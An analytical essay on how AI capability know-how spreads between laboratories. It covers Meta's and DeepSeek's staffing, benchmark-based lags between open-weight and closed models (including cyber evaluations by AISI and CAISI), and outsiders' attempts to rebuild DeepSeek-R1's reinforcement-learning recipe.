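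In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. By the end of the month Meta had recruited about a dozen researchers, mainly from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Several had been colleagues at OpenAI, including Shengjia Zhao, whom Meta made the division's chief scientist. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI teams. Meta's capital spending, much of it on data centres, rose from about $39 billion in 2024 to about $72 billion in 2025.

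The division's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026. Epoch AI had written in a footnote to its essay on compute-poor laboratories, published the day before, that the results of the hiring spree were still to be seen. Muse Spark scores 155.1 on Epoch AI's index, against 157.7 for GPT-5.4 Pro, the best model at the time. On 5 February, Anthropic and OpenAI had both released models that score slightly higher than Muse Spark, so Meta was roughly two months behind, though the scores are quite uncertain.

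Meta changed its staff, chips and organisation within a few months, so the outcome cannot be attributed to any one of these changes. Extra chips alone are the least convincing explanation, because Meta already had far more chips than DeepSeek when it released Llama 4. But they may have mattered a great deal once the company had people who knew how to use them. The effects of the hiring and the reorganisation are even harder to separate, because the new staff joined to run the new division.

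Part of the improvement needs no explanation specific to Meta. The day before Muse Spark appeared, the Chinese company Zhipu AI released GLM-5.1, an open-weight model that scores 149.9. A rich laboratory that only kept up with open models would therefore have scored about 150, which leaves about five points for the hires, the chips and the reorganisation to explain. The ranges for the two models' scores also overlap.

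OpenAI released GPT-5 a few weeks after losing researchers to Meta, and the company still had the highest-scoring model the following April. The researchers took what they knew to Meta, but the colleagues, code and records that remained seem to have been enough for OpenAI to carry on. This fits the view that know-how is duplicated across a leading laboratory, although OpenAI could also hire replacements for some of the researchers who left.

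The sums Meta paid are weaker evidence. They show that its managers believed a few people could bring something valuable with them, and a company may also pay to keep such people away from a competitor.

### DeepSeek's home-trained staff

If know-how spread only through people, DeepSeek should have needed veterans of the leading American laboratories. Zegart and Johnston (2025) looked for them in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*. Using OpenAlex, a public database of research publications, they traced the careers of the 223 people credited on five DeepSeek papers between January 2024 and February 2025.

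Of the 201 authors with known affiliations, 111 had only ever been at Chinese institutions, and 49 had been at an American one at some point, most of them for a single year. The share with purely Chinese careers was almost the same in 2026, after two more papers had brought the total number of authors to 356.

The company's core researchers were more likely to have spent time abroad. Of the 31 authors who worked on all five papers, the database had affiliations for 28. Half of these had spent time abroad, eight of them in the United States. They include Zhihong Shao, who led the paper that introduced GRPO. But the American institutions on the list are mainly universities, and the only developer of frontier models among them is Google, with one author.

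The data are not clean. The author lists include data annotators and business staff as well as researchers. The database also appears to confuse people who share a name, because the American institutions include the drug company Pfizer, a children's hospital and an electric-power institute. It counts Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, among researchers who moved back and forth between China and the United States, but ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translation of a July 2024 Chinese article based on an interview with him, stresses that his background was entirely local. Mistakes of this kind would mostly add foreign experience that belongs to somebody else, so the true share of home-trained staff is probably higher than 55%.

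The same errors weaken another of the study's findings. Zegart and Johnston argue that DeepSeek's staff were "not so green after all" because they averaged 61 publications each. That average is surprisingly high for a company whose founder described his team as mostly recent graduates and doctoral students, and it may include other people's publications. The median of 24 is more believable and still suggests considerable research experience. Liang's own account is also slightly oversimplified. He told the interviewers that nobody on the team behind the company's V2 model had returned from overseas, but the study lists several core members who had spent time abroad. He may have meant that DeepSeek had not recruited anyone from a foreign employer.

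DeepSeek seems to have acquired its know-how mostly from publications, open models and its own trials. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that paid for it, had 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, and Liang said the fund's technical work went back 16 years. One of DeepSeek's best-known designs, multi-head latent attention (MLA), reduces the memory a model needs while it answers. One young researcher had the idea, and a team then spent months making it work. In 2024 Liang estimated that the best Chinese laboratories needed four times the compute of the best foreign ones, twice as much because their model designs were weaker and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently. DeepSeek's later results suggest that it closed much of that gap without hiring the people who had put the foreign laboratories ahead.

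Informal contact could still have contributed, since researchers at different companies talk to one another. A publication database would also miss anybody who had worked at OpenAI without publishing. Knowledge also moves in the other direction, and a former OpenAI employee, Andrew Carr, applied the training setup in DeepSeek's V2 paper to his own models.

### What insiders say, and why they might say it

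Liang has made the fullest case that organisation matters. In the 2024 interview, the journalists asked what would protect DeepSeek if it published designs, such as MLA, that others could copy. He answered that keeping models closed gives only a temporary advantage, and that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team, which accumulated know-how and formed a culture capable of innovation. Later in the interview he said, "There are no secrets in technology, but replication requires time and cost."

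He had an interest in saying this, because a founder who gives his models away needs another account of what makes his company valuable. He said himself that publishing earns respect and attracts talent. He was also describing what protects DeepSeek from its competitors, which may differ from what holds it back. He named the restrictions on advanced chips as the obstacle and said money had never been the problem.

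Half of his account proved right. Moonshot built its Kimi K2 models on the architecture that DeepSeek had published, so rivals did copy the design. But DeepSeek's team and culture had not kept it clearly ahead of a Chinese competitor of similar size. By January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index, against 146.5 for DeepSeek's V3.2, released eight weeks earlier, a difference within the margin of error.

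In the summer of 2026, notes leaked from a four-hour session with Liang. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* describes the audience as investors, while Fortune's *While Silicon Valley races to adopt China's brutal 996 culture* (2026) describes it as staff. Liang called his employees "regular people" whose strength was teamwork. He said that, for good research, assigned work should take up no more than half of a researcher's time, with the rest left for projects of their own choosing, as long as there is compute for them. ChinaTalk thinks he praised ordinary people partly to keep attention off individual researchers. The praise also suits an employer whose best staff could earn more elsewhere. Epoch AI puts early-career pay at OpenAI and Anthropic at about twice DeepSeek's, even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living.

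On 27 December 2024, the day after DeepSeek released its V3 model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X, "It is (relatively) easy to copy something that you know works." He added that doing something new is extremely hard when nobody knows whether it will work. *Why DeepSeek's new AI model thinks it's ChatGPT*, a news article published the same day, presented the post as a dig at DeepSeek and others. The article was about signs that V3 had learned from ChatGPT's outputs, so Altman may have meant that kind of copying more than the advantage of knowing that a result is possible.

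Altman's view of followers has changed. In 2023 he said it was "totally hopeless" for start-ups with around $10 million to compete with OpenAI at training such models, as Windows Central recalled after R1 appeared. That is compatible with his later remark that copying is easy if it is easy only for those with a great deal of money. Both remarks also flatter OpenAI, first as a company nobody could catch and then as the one that had done the hard part. The speed of the followers after o1 fits the later remark, but replication lags cannot test his claim that the original work was the hard part.

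Sholto Douglas, who was then helping to build Google's Gemini models, described the daily work in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *How LLMs actually think* (March 2024). A researcher has an idea, tries it on models of several sizes, and works out why it failed. He thought most people would be surprised by how much of the job is "interpreting and understanding what goes wrong". By his account, researchers have long lists of ideas but struggle to choose among them with poor information, because a change that helps a small model can hurt a large one. Laboratories therefore have to keep training large models, since some of the information appears only at that size.

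Douglas was describing his own skill, so he had some reason to present it as rare. But he was not disparaging a competitor, and his account agrees with other evidence. The engineers who trained OPT-175B also found small trials an imperfect guide, and the weapons designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed valued the same kind of judgement. If he is right, laboratories gain this judgement largely by using compute on large runs.

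The judgement may not take long to acquire, though. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said that Douglas was already among the most important people behind Gemini after only a year and a half in the field. The weapons designers thought a newcomer needed about five years. Douglas learned inside Google, with access to its chips and colleagues, so his case shows how quickly an organisation can teach a talented person. By the time of the Dwarkesh Podcast's *How Does Claude 4 Think?*, he had taken the skill to Anthropic, where he worked on scaling reinforcement learning.

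Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, is the only one of the four who emphasised a gap that followers were not closing. He spoke on 10 January 2026 at a Beijing summit that Zhipu co-hosted, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports his warning that strong open models from China could mislead people about the race, and that the gap with the United States might be widening because American companies had many unreleased models. At the same event, Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20%, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*.

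Tang had just taken Zhipu public in Hong Kong, so saying that his industry was falling behind went against his immediate interest, which makes the statement more credible. But it could also help win support for more chips and state funding. Zhipu's released models do not show a widening gap. GLM-4.6 was 8.6 points behind the best model on Epoch AI's index in September 2025, GLM-4.7 was 9.6 behind in December, and GLM-5.1 was 7.8 behind in April 2026. Tang's argument, however, was about unreleased models, which no public index covers. If he was right that American companies hold back more of their best work than Chinese ones, lags between public releases understate the real gap.

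Liang, Altman and Douglas had different commercial interests, but none of them treated access to a known idea as the main difficulty. Liang and Douglas saw the hard part as getting the idea to work, while Altman placed it earlier, in betting on something unproven. Their agreement is stronger evidence than any one of the statements, though all three were speaking for laboratories that already had good researchers and plenty of chips.

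### Separating people from chips

DeepSeek's staffing is strong evidence that a laboratory can match the leading companies without hiring their veterans. Llama 4 shows that chips, money and experienced staff do not guarantee a frontier model. xAI shows that a new organisation can produce one in less than a decade, at least when its founders have done similar work elsewhere.

It is much harder to estimate from these cases how much each input contributed. Good researchers prefer employers with plenty of compute, so people and chips tend to arrive together. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent, in a country with fewer advanced chips, but his move is also hard to learn from. He made his first public appearance in the new role only in January 2026, and Tencent's later results will also depend on everything else the company does.

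The companies in this section are also the ones that people still write about. Inflection AI, an American start-up, raised more than $1 billion and planned one of the world's largest chip clusters, but most of its staff left for Microsoft in 2024. Any estimate of how quickly a rich newcomer can reach the frontier should include companies like Inflection as well as xAI.

Newer organisations may appear to learn faster partly because they have more published methods to draw on. A company that started in 2023 could read far more than one that started in 2021. When xAI released Grok 4, DeepSeek's description of how it trained R1 had been public for almost six months.

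xAI comes closest to the situation that matters for automated research, in which capable individuals have a great deal of compute but none of a leading organisation's code or records. Its founders and the people they hired reached parity on a public index in 28 months, apparently at a high cost in compute. xAI has not disclosed how much of the 28 months its staff spent learning and how much they spent waiting for the Memphis data centre.

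## How many months behind: measurements from benchmarks

xAI's 28 months ended when Grok 4 equalled OpenAI's o3 on a benchmark index. Researchers now compute dates like this for every notable release, hoping for something that case reports cannot supply, a general figure for how far followers trail the leaders. Their figures disagree, even about a single model. On 16 June 2026 Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2. Depending on the test, it was between 3.4 months and nearly seven months behind closed models.

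### Turning scores into months

On a graph with dates along the bottom and test scores up the side, the best closed model to date forms a line that steps up with each new record, and the best open-weight model forms a lower one. The horizontal distance between the two lines is the matched-score lag, the time between a leading model's release and the release of a follower that scores at least as high. The vertical distance is the score gap on a given day.

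Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-5.4 Pro, the best closed model that day, scores 157.7, a gap of 6.1 points. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 159.4 and widened the gap to 7.8 points.

The lag depends on which earlier model Kimi K2.6 is compared with. It beat GPT-5 (150.0), which OpenAI had released 256 days earlier, but fell short of Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which Google had released 153 days earlier. The lag is therefore over eight months counting from GPT-5 and five months counting from Gemini 3 Pro.

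Most published series count the second way:

lag = D − T(S)

A follower model's lag is the time between its release and the first date on which a closed model scored at least as high. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026), applies this measure to the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level GPT-5.4 had reached on 5 March, 103 days before GLM-5.2's release, so the lag was 3.4 months. The best closed model by then, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60, nine points more than GLM-5.2.

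An open model's lag keeps growing after its release. Raschka calculates that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1 when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind on 3 December, because no better open model had appeared. Averaging the lag over all days therefore gives a higher figure than averaging it over release days. If a model comes out L days behind and stays the best open model for g days, its average lag over that period is L + g/2. For Kimi K3.1 Pro's first 29 days, that is 64 + 14.5 = 78.5 days.

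A model can score almost as well as another and still be months behind it. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, writes in its *AI Index Report 2026* that the distance between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". That describes scores, which bunch together when a test becomes too easy. On a set of competition mathematics problems, for example, GLM-5.2 got 97.8%, within a point of GPT-5.5, but broader measures put it months behind.

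### The published series

Epoch AI has published two averages, using different methods. In October 2025, for each score that open models had reached since January 2023, it measured how much earlier closed models had reached it. It counted an open model as caught up once the difference in scores was no longer statistically significant, so DeepSeek-V2, at 125, caught up with GPT-4, at 126, after about 14 months. The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI's headline rounds the average to three. The lag varied a great deal. It disappeared in the summer of 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, and returned in September when OpenAI released o1-mini. Raschka, using a different index, puts the same Llama model 71 days behind.

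For its second average, Epoch AI took the best open model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found the last day on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To test for significance, it recomputed the index many times from resampled scores and counted the open model as level if it won in at least 5% of the recomputations. The average lag was four months, or six when the open model had to have a higher score outright.

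Epoch AI describes the change from three months to four as a slight widening. The two figures provide little evidence of a trend, because four months lies within the earlier estimate's confidence interval and the method changed between estimates.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures models' hacking skills to learn how long defenders have before anyone can download a model that hacks as well as today's closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that open models released between January and September 2025 trailed by six to ten months. Two models from the spring and summer of 2026 trailed by four to seven months. In October 2026, Epoch AI's running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, put GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind on a cyber version of Epoch's index.

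A third group, Lyptus Research, measured the longest hacking tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a human. The Decoder reports that open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months. The task length closed models could handle had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so open models could handle tasks about half as long.

Cloutier and colleagues compared catch-up times era by era and found 8.5 months for reasoning models and less for the current era of agents. Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 in six. The researchers conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. That is a strong claim to base on three eras, especially when one of the two agent comparisons shows a fall only from 8.5 months to six. The likelier conclusion is that catch-up times have shortened.

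| Source | Test | Period or model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months on average |
| Epoch AI | ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 by the strict rule |
| Epoch AI | Cyber version of the ECI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | Open models of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
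| AISI | The same | Two open models of April and June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Record-setting open models to June 2026 | 2.2 to 9.8 months |
| Raschka | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Flagship open models, 2024 to 2026 | Roughly 2 to 6 months at launch |
| Cloutier and colleagues | A different set of tests for each era | First closed model of the reasoning and agent eras | 8.5 months, then 4.8 to 6 |

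### One model, six answers

GLM-5.2 is the best model for comparing these methods because several organisations tested it within two months of its release. One was the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. The assessment rated it similar to GPT-5.2 overall and to Claude Opus 4.6 in hacking.

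| Test | Closed model with a similar score | That model's release | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 103 days (3.4 months) |
| AISI's 70 narrow hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| CAISI's hacking measure | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| CAISI's overall measure | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 187 days (6.1 months) |
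| Cloutier and colleagues' composite | GPT-5.2, which it passed | 11 December 2025 | 187 days (6.1 months) |
| AISI's long simulated attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 204 days (6.7 months) |

Part of the spread comes from rounding, because a lag can only start on the release date of a closed model. Cloutier and colleagues count one new closed model from OpenAI and Anthropic combined every 51 days on average in the agent era. A difference of a point or two on a test can therefore change which closed model a follower is compared with and change its lag by a month or more.

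The rest comes mostly from what the tests measure. AISI's narrow tasks each need one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, and models get five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 matched the February models at all four levels of difficulty. The long simulation, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. The result does not show whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI treats the longer lag as weaker evidence because AISI has far fewer simulations than narrow tasks.

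CAISI's overall figure comes from a method that psychologists developed for school examinations. It gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer program then finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks. CAISI sets the scale so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by 10. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger solves it about 10 times in 11. Unlike a simple average, this method can combine benchmarks that not every model has been run on. It also assumes that a task that is hard for one model is hard for all of them, which holds less well when laboratories specialise. For example, GLM-5.2 was stronger at hacking than at most other things, which a single value of θ cannot show.

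Estimates of the lag vary even more for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released on 24 April 2026. On the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb puts it 2.2 months behind Claude Sonnet 4.6, the smallest lag on that record. On AISI's narrow tasks it was five months behind. In the long simulation it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the strongest hacking models even at release.

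### Tuning to public tests

Developers can train on a public benchmark's questions by accident, through web pages that reproduce them, or deliberately train on similar ones. Cloutier and colleagues describe how developers can raise a public score by building reinforcement-learning tasks that closely mimic the benchmark. This improves the model, but more on the benchmark than elsewhere. If followers do more of this than leaders, public benchmarks will understate how far behind the followers are. Epoch AI thinks this is plausible because open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks.

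CAISI's software tests show how large the difference can be. In SWE-bench Verified, a well-known public benchmark, a model fixes real bugs in open-source programs. In PortBench, CAISI's own unpublished test, a model rewrites a program in another programming language and must pass hidden checks.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% |
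| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% |

Treating the scores as success rates and converting them to CAISI's scale gives GPT-5.5 a lead over GLM-5.2 of about 60 points on the public test and 280 on the private one. Zhipu claimed that GLM-5.2 fell roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 only two months before. But on PortBench, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6, which was more than four months old.

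Secrecy may not be the only cause, since PortBench tasks are also long and GLM-5.2 fell further behind in AISI's long simulation too. Closed models' rankings also shift: Claude Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 on the public test but lost to it on the private one.

An informal tally of 17 benchmarks in 2026 found open models eight to ten months behind on private tests, nearly twice the four to six months on public ones. Its compilers used a language model to make most of the decisions about which results to include. Some of the private tests were not fully private, and closed developers had better access to them, which would have inflated the gap. The direction of the result agrees with CAISI's and Epoch AI's findings, but the exact ratio deserves little weight.

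Epoch AI also tested models on photographs of three pieces of IKEA furniture at various stages of assembly, which few developers are likely to have trained for. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in 10 months, and open models trailed by about seven months. The benchmark has only 60 photographs, but the lag is similar on other unfamiliar tests.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a counterexample. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gives the model an Elo rating of 1543 on AA-Briefcase, a private test of office work with thousands of input files. Only Claude Fable 5 is rated higher, at 1574, and a 31-point lead means it would win about 54% of direct comparisons. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K2.6, was rated 727 points below Kimi K3. If Moonshot had raised Kimi K3's scores mainly by practising for public tests, the model should have done much worse on this private one.

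### When the test changes

On 27 October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 5 of its index, the first in which private datasets make up the majority. The news site PYMNTS reported that the change was meant to stop laboratories from training on most of the test. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place the next day, and Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro a week later.

To measure the effect of tuning, an analyst has to score the same pair of models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro and Fable 5.1, on both versions of the index. The test and the leader changed within a day of each other, so any widening of Kimi K3.1 Pro's gap to the leader could come from either change or both. Suppose a follower trails the old leader by three points on the old version and the new leader by eight on the new version. If the old leader scores two points below the new one on the new version, the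 follower trails the old leader by six points there. The new test then accounts for three of the five extra points, and the stronger leader accounts for the other two.

Raschka avoided the problem by using the Progress Index, a second index from the same company that keeps a common scale over time. On it, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on 3 December. The 64-day lag at release that he calculated is unaffected by when the other index changed, but it depends on the Progress Index's mix of tests. A lag calculated on mostly private tests could be longer.

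Less visible revisions to an index also matter. On 16 June, the day Zhipu released GLM-5.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) moved its main index towards long tasks with software tools and replaced two of its tests with harder ones. The lag of 3.4 months is based on this revised index, applied retrospectively to every earlier model. yaroslavvb warns that models from 2023 score so low on today's tests that their order is unreliable, and left one out of the series because the index ranked it above models that were clearly stronger.

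### Servers, settings and dates

Anyone can run an open-weight model, so its benchmark score depends partly on who runs it. Owners of private tests have a reason to avoid the developer's own service, because using it would let the developer see the questions. They may run the model through another company instead, and small errors in that company's setup would lower the score and make the lag look longer. This risk is greatest on private tests, so hosting may explain some of the difference between private and public results.

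CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. It used a version that stores each parameter in eight bits instead of 16, because Zhipu appears to serve the same version to its customers. To check for mistakes, it reproduced two of Zhipu's published results. Scores were 5 to 10% lower when the instructions left out the answer format that Zhipu recommends for mathematics. That drop would have moved GLM-5.2 from level with the best closed models to last place on some of the mathematics tests.

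AISI thinks its results slightly underestimate open models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. CAISI gave closed models an advantage in its tests by switching off the system-level safeguards that block dangerous requests, so its figures compare what the models can do rather than what a customer would get.

The choice of release date can change the measured lag by days or months. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service from 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. Raschka's lag of 95 days matches the time from OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 on 23 April to 27 July. Counting to the opening of the service would make the lag 84 days.

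The leader's delay between training and release is longer. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, 114 days after it finished training Mythos, assuming that training ended in mid-February. Amazon released its open model Ergo on 1 December, 175 days after Fable 5, the first closed model to score as high. On that estimate, Amazon finished training 289 days after Anthropic, less the time it held Ergo before release. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI held GPT-4 for even longer, so such delays are not new and do not explain why catch-up times have shortened.

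Tang Jie's point about unreleased models applies to all these series. Epoch AI adds that it can score only models with enough public results, so some released models are missing from its comparison too.

### Level in what?

Evaluations of Kimi K3 gave very different results within a few weeks of its launch. On 17 July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed it third in the world with 57 points, three behind Claude Fable 5. It scored higher than Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' composite of agent benchmarks. It was far behind in hacking, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. On 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, those models took full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3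 in none.

The hacking result is preliminary. Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, the two institutes could run only some of their tests, so their aggregate estimate for Kimi K3 rests on a single benchmark and has a wide margin of error. But the gap on both tests is too large for that uncertainty to explain. Kimi K3 did complete the whole simulated attack in one of its 10 attempts, while GLM-5.2's average result fell far short of that.

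Cloutier's team still uses Fable 5 for its daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around its models, such as its coding tool Claude Code. If that software is part of what makes a frontier system useful, a laboratory can match the model's scores and still lack something the leader's engineers have built.

Each result is accurate for its own test. A follower that looks level on coding and office work may be half a year or more behind on work that developers train for less, or that closed developers have reasons to pursue harder. Averaging over many tests hides these differences.

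### What the lags imply about know-how

A matched-score lag measures the time between the releases of two models with the same score, which can be shorter than the time it takes to copy a model. DeepSeek released V4 Pro 66 days after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1. Because these lags are so short, both companies probably either started before they could see the model they matched or only refined a base model they already had. They were developing models along similar lines to Anthropic and reached the same score about two months later.

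The short lags are therefore better evidence about shared knowledge than about speed of imitation. Companies that work separately and cannot see each other's code have stayed within a few months of one another through the arrival of reasoning models and then agents. Within half a year, the best followers seem to find, read about or extract whatever each leader discovers, and part of the extraction may be distillation.

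The closed laboratories are even closer to one another. By 17 July 2026, six laboratories had a model scoring above 50 on the Artificial Analysis index, up from two in early June. One of the six was Meta, which had been well behind a year before. The top three models came from three different companies.

These figures describe only the quickest followers. Of the 324 open models that yaroslavvb tracked, 23 set a new record for open models. The other 301 came from groups that were further behind or had other aims, such as building small and cheap models. A series of the best open models at each date leaves out every group that tried and failed, so it cannot show how long a typical laboratory would need.

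Amazon's best open model, Ergo, was 175 days behind the frontier at release, compared with 64 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of computing capacity, so it should have been ahead if compute alone set the order. The case is only suggestive, because Amazon may have held back stronger models or cared less about this one, but it resembles Meta's trouble with Llama 4.

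Followers do best on short tasks with answers that a program can check, and worst on long ones. Benchmark scores alone don't show why. A shortage of know-how could be the cause, if training for long tasks depends on realistic practice environments and records of how customers use a model, which the leaders have more of. A shortage of compute could also be the cause, because training on long tasks takes a lot of it.

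The published averages also include only the gaps that followers have closed. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and from GPT-5.5. In July, Kimi K3 was still far behind both models on those tests. The lag can't be measured until an open model catches up, so the averages leave it out for now. AISI warns that its figure of four to seven months does not predict how soon that will happen.

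Two models can also reach the same total score by different methods. GLM-5.2 was level with GPT-5.2 overall and with the newer Opus 4.6 in hacking, but well behind Opus 4.6 at rewriting programs. If Zhipu had reproduced OpenAI's or Anthropic's training, GLM-5.2's results should have resembled those of that company's model from test to test. Its strengths and weaknesses differ from both models', which suggests that Zhipu reached a similar total by a different route.

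## Rebuilding a result from its published description

Outsiders' attempts to follow a laboratory's published method test written knowledge better than a matched score does. If their first attempt succeeds, the text and the tools already public were enough. If it falls short, the size of the gap and the time they need to close it roughly measure what the text left out.

DeepSeek-R1 is the best case of this kind because DeepSeek described its method but did not release its training data or training code. On the Open Source Initiative's forum, one contributor said the "secret sauce" was in the missing code.

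### Attempts to rebuild R1

About a week after the release, Hugging Face started Open-R1, a public project to rebuild R1 together with its data and code. According to SourcePulse's *open-r1*, the engineers planned to collect a dataset of R1's answers, reproduce the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, and then take a base model through the full training sequence.

Hugging Face's team began by running DeepSeek's published weights on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. *Open-R1*, the team's progress report from the end of the first week, confirms the scores DeepSeek had reported. This check was useful because a faulty test setup can make a successful reproduction look like a failure.

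Hugging Face then released 220,000 mathematics problems, each with two to four solutions written by R1. It reports in the project's repository, *open r1* (2025), that models trained on this dataset match DeepSeek's distilled models, the smaller open models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's answers. Figures in a survey by Zhang, Deng and colleagues, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), only partly support this. Open-R1's 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.6% on MATH-500, close to the 92.8% of DeepSeek's model of that size. On the harder AIME 2024 it scored 36.7% against 55.5%, a gap of about six questions out of 30. The two models started from different versions of the same base, and the groups may have tested them differently. In any case, this stage needed R1's outputs, so it is a poor test of DeepSeek's written description.

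R1's reinforcement learning is a better example of rebuilding from a published description. The survey lists 15 projects that tried it in roughly the first hundred days after R1's release. All of them rewarded correct answers, as DeepSeek had, but only five used GRPO as published. Three used the older PPO, and seven used a modified or newer algorithm. None of the 15 started from a model with more than 32 billion parameters, while R1-Zero has 671 billion, so none replicated R1 itself. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes this kind of training on a model with a trillion parameters, but it appeared 18 months after R1.

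### Six versions of one recipe

In a side experiment, DeepSeek applied the R1-Zero recipe to Qwen2.5-32B, a base model that Alibaba had published, and the resulting model scored 47% on AIME 2024. This made a fairer comparison possible, because outsiders could download the same base model and follow the recipe.

In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance and Tsinghua University rebuilt a result from its published description. Their first run, with plain GRPO, scored 30%. After finding and fixing the problems, they published a score of 50% on 17 March 2025, eight weeks after DeepSeek released R1.

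| Version | What changed | AIME 2024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | | 30 | |
| + overlong filtering | Training ignores answers that hit the length limit | 36 | +6 |
| + Clip-Higher | Updates can do more to encourage unlikely tokens | 38 | +2 |
| + soft overlong punishment | Very long answers lose reward gradually | 41 | +3 |
| + token-level loss | Every token counts equally, whatever the length of its answer | 42 | +1 |
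| + dynamic sampling | Training skips questions that teach nothing | 50 | +8 |
| DeepSeek's own run | | 47 | |

Two of the fixes concern length. The program cuts off any answer that reaches 20,480 tokens and, by default, penalises it, even if the reasoning was sound up to that point. Ignoring such answers removed a misleading signal. The group then added a penalty for answers longer than 16,384 tokens:

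penalty = (length − 16,384) ÷ 4,096

A correct answer normally earns 1, so one of 18,432 tokens earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The model learns to be briefer without a sudden drop in reward.

Clip-Higher loosens the clip ratio, which limits how much credit training gives for raising a token's probability. The usual limit is 1.2 times the old probability, so training gives credit for raising a 1% token only until it reaches 1.2%, while a 90% token can rise almost to certainty. Unlikely words that might have started a new line of reasoning hardly became more likely, and the answers to some questions became nearly identical. Yu's group raised the limit to 1.28 times the old probability.

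Plain GRPO also averages the loss within each answer before averaging across answers. A token in a 10,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer, so training did too little to discourage long stretches of gibberish. Averaging over all tokens raised the score by only one point, but it made training steadier.

The largest gain came from dynamic sampling, which discards questions whose 16 answers are all right or all wrong and draws others until the batch is full. The model learns nothing from such questions under GRPO. If it solves a question 95% of the time, all 16 answers are right in 0.95¹⁶ = 44% of cases. Without dynamic sampling, more of each batch would be wasted as the model improves.

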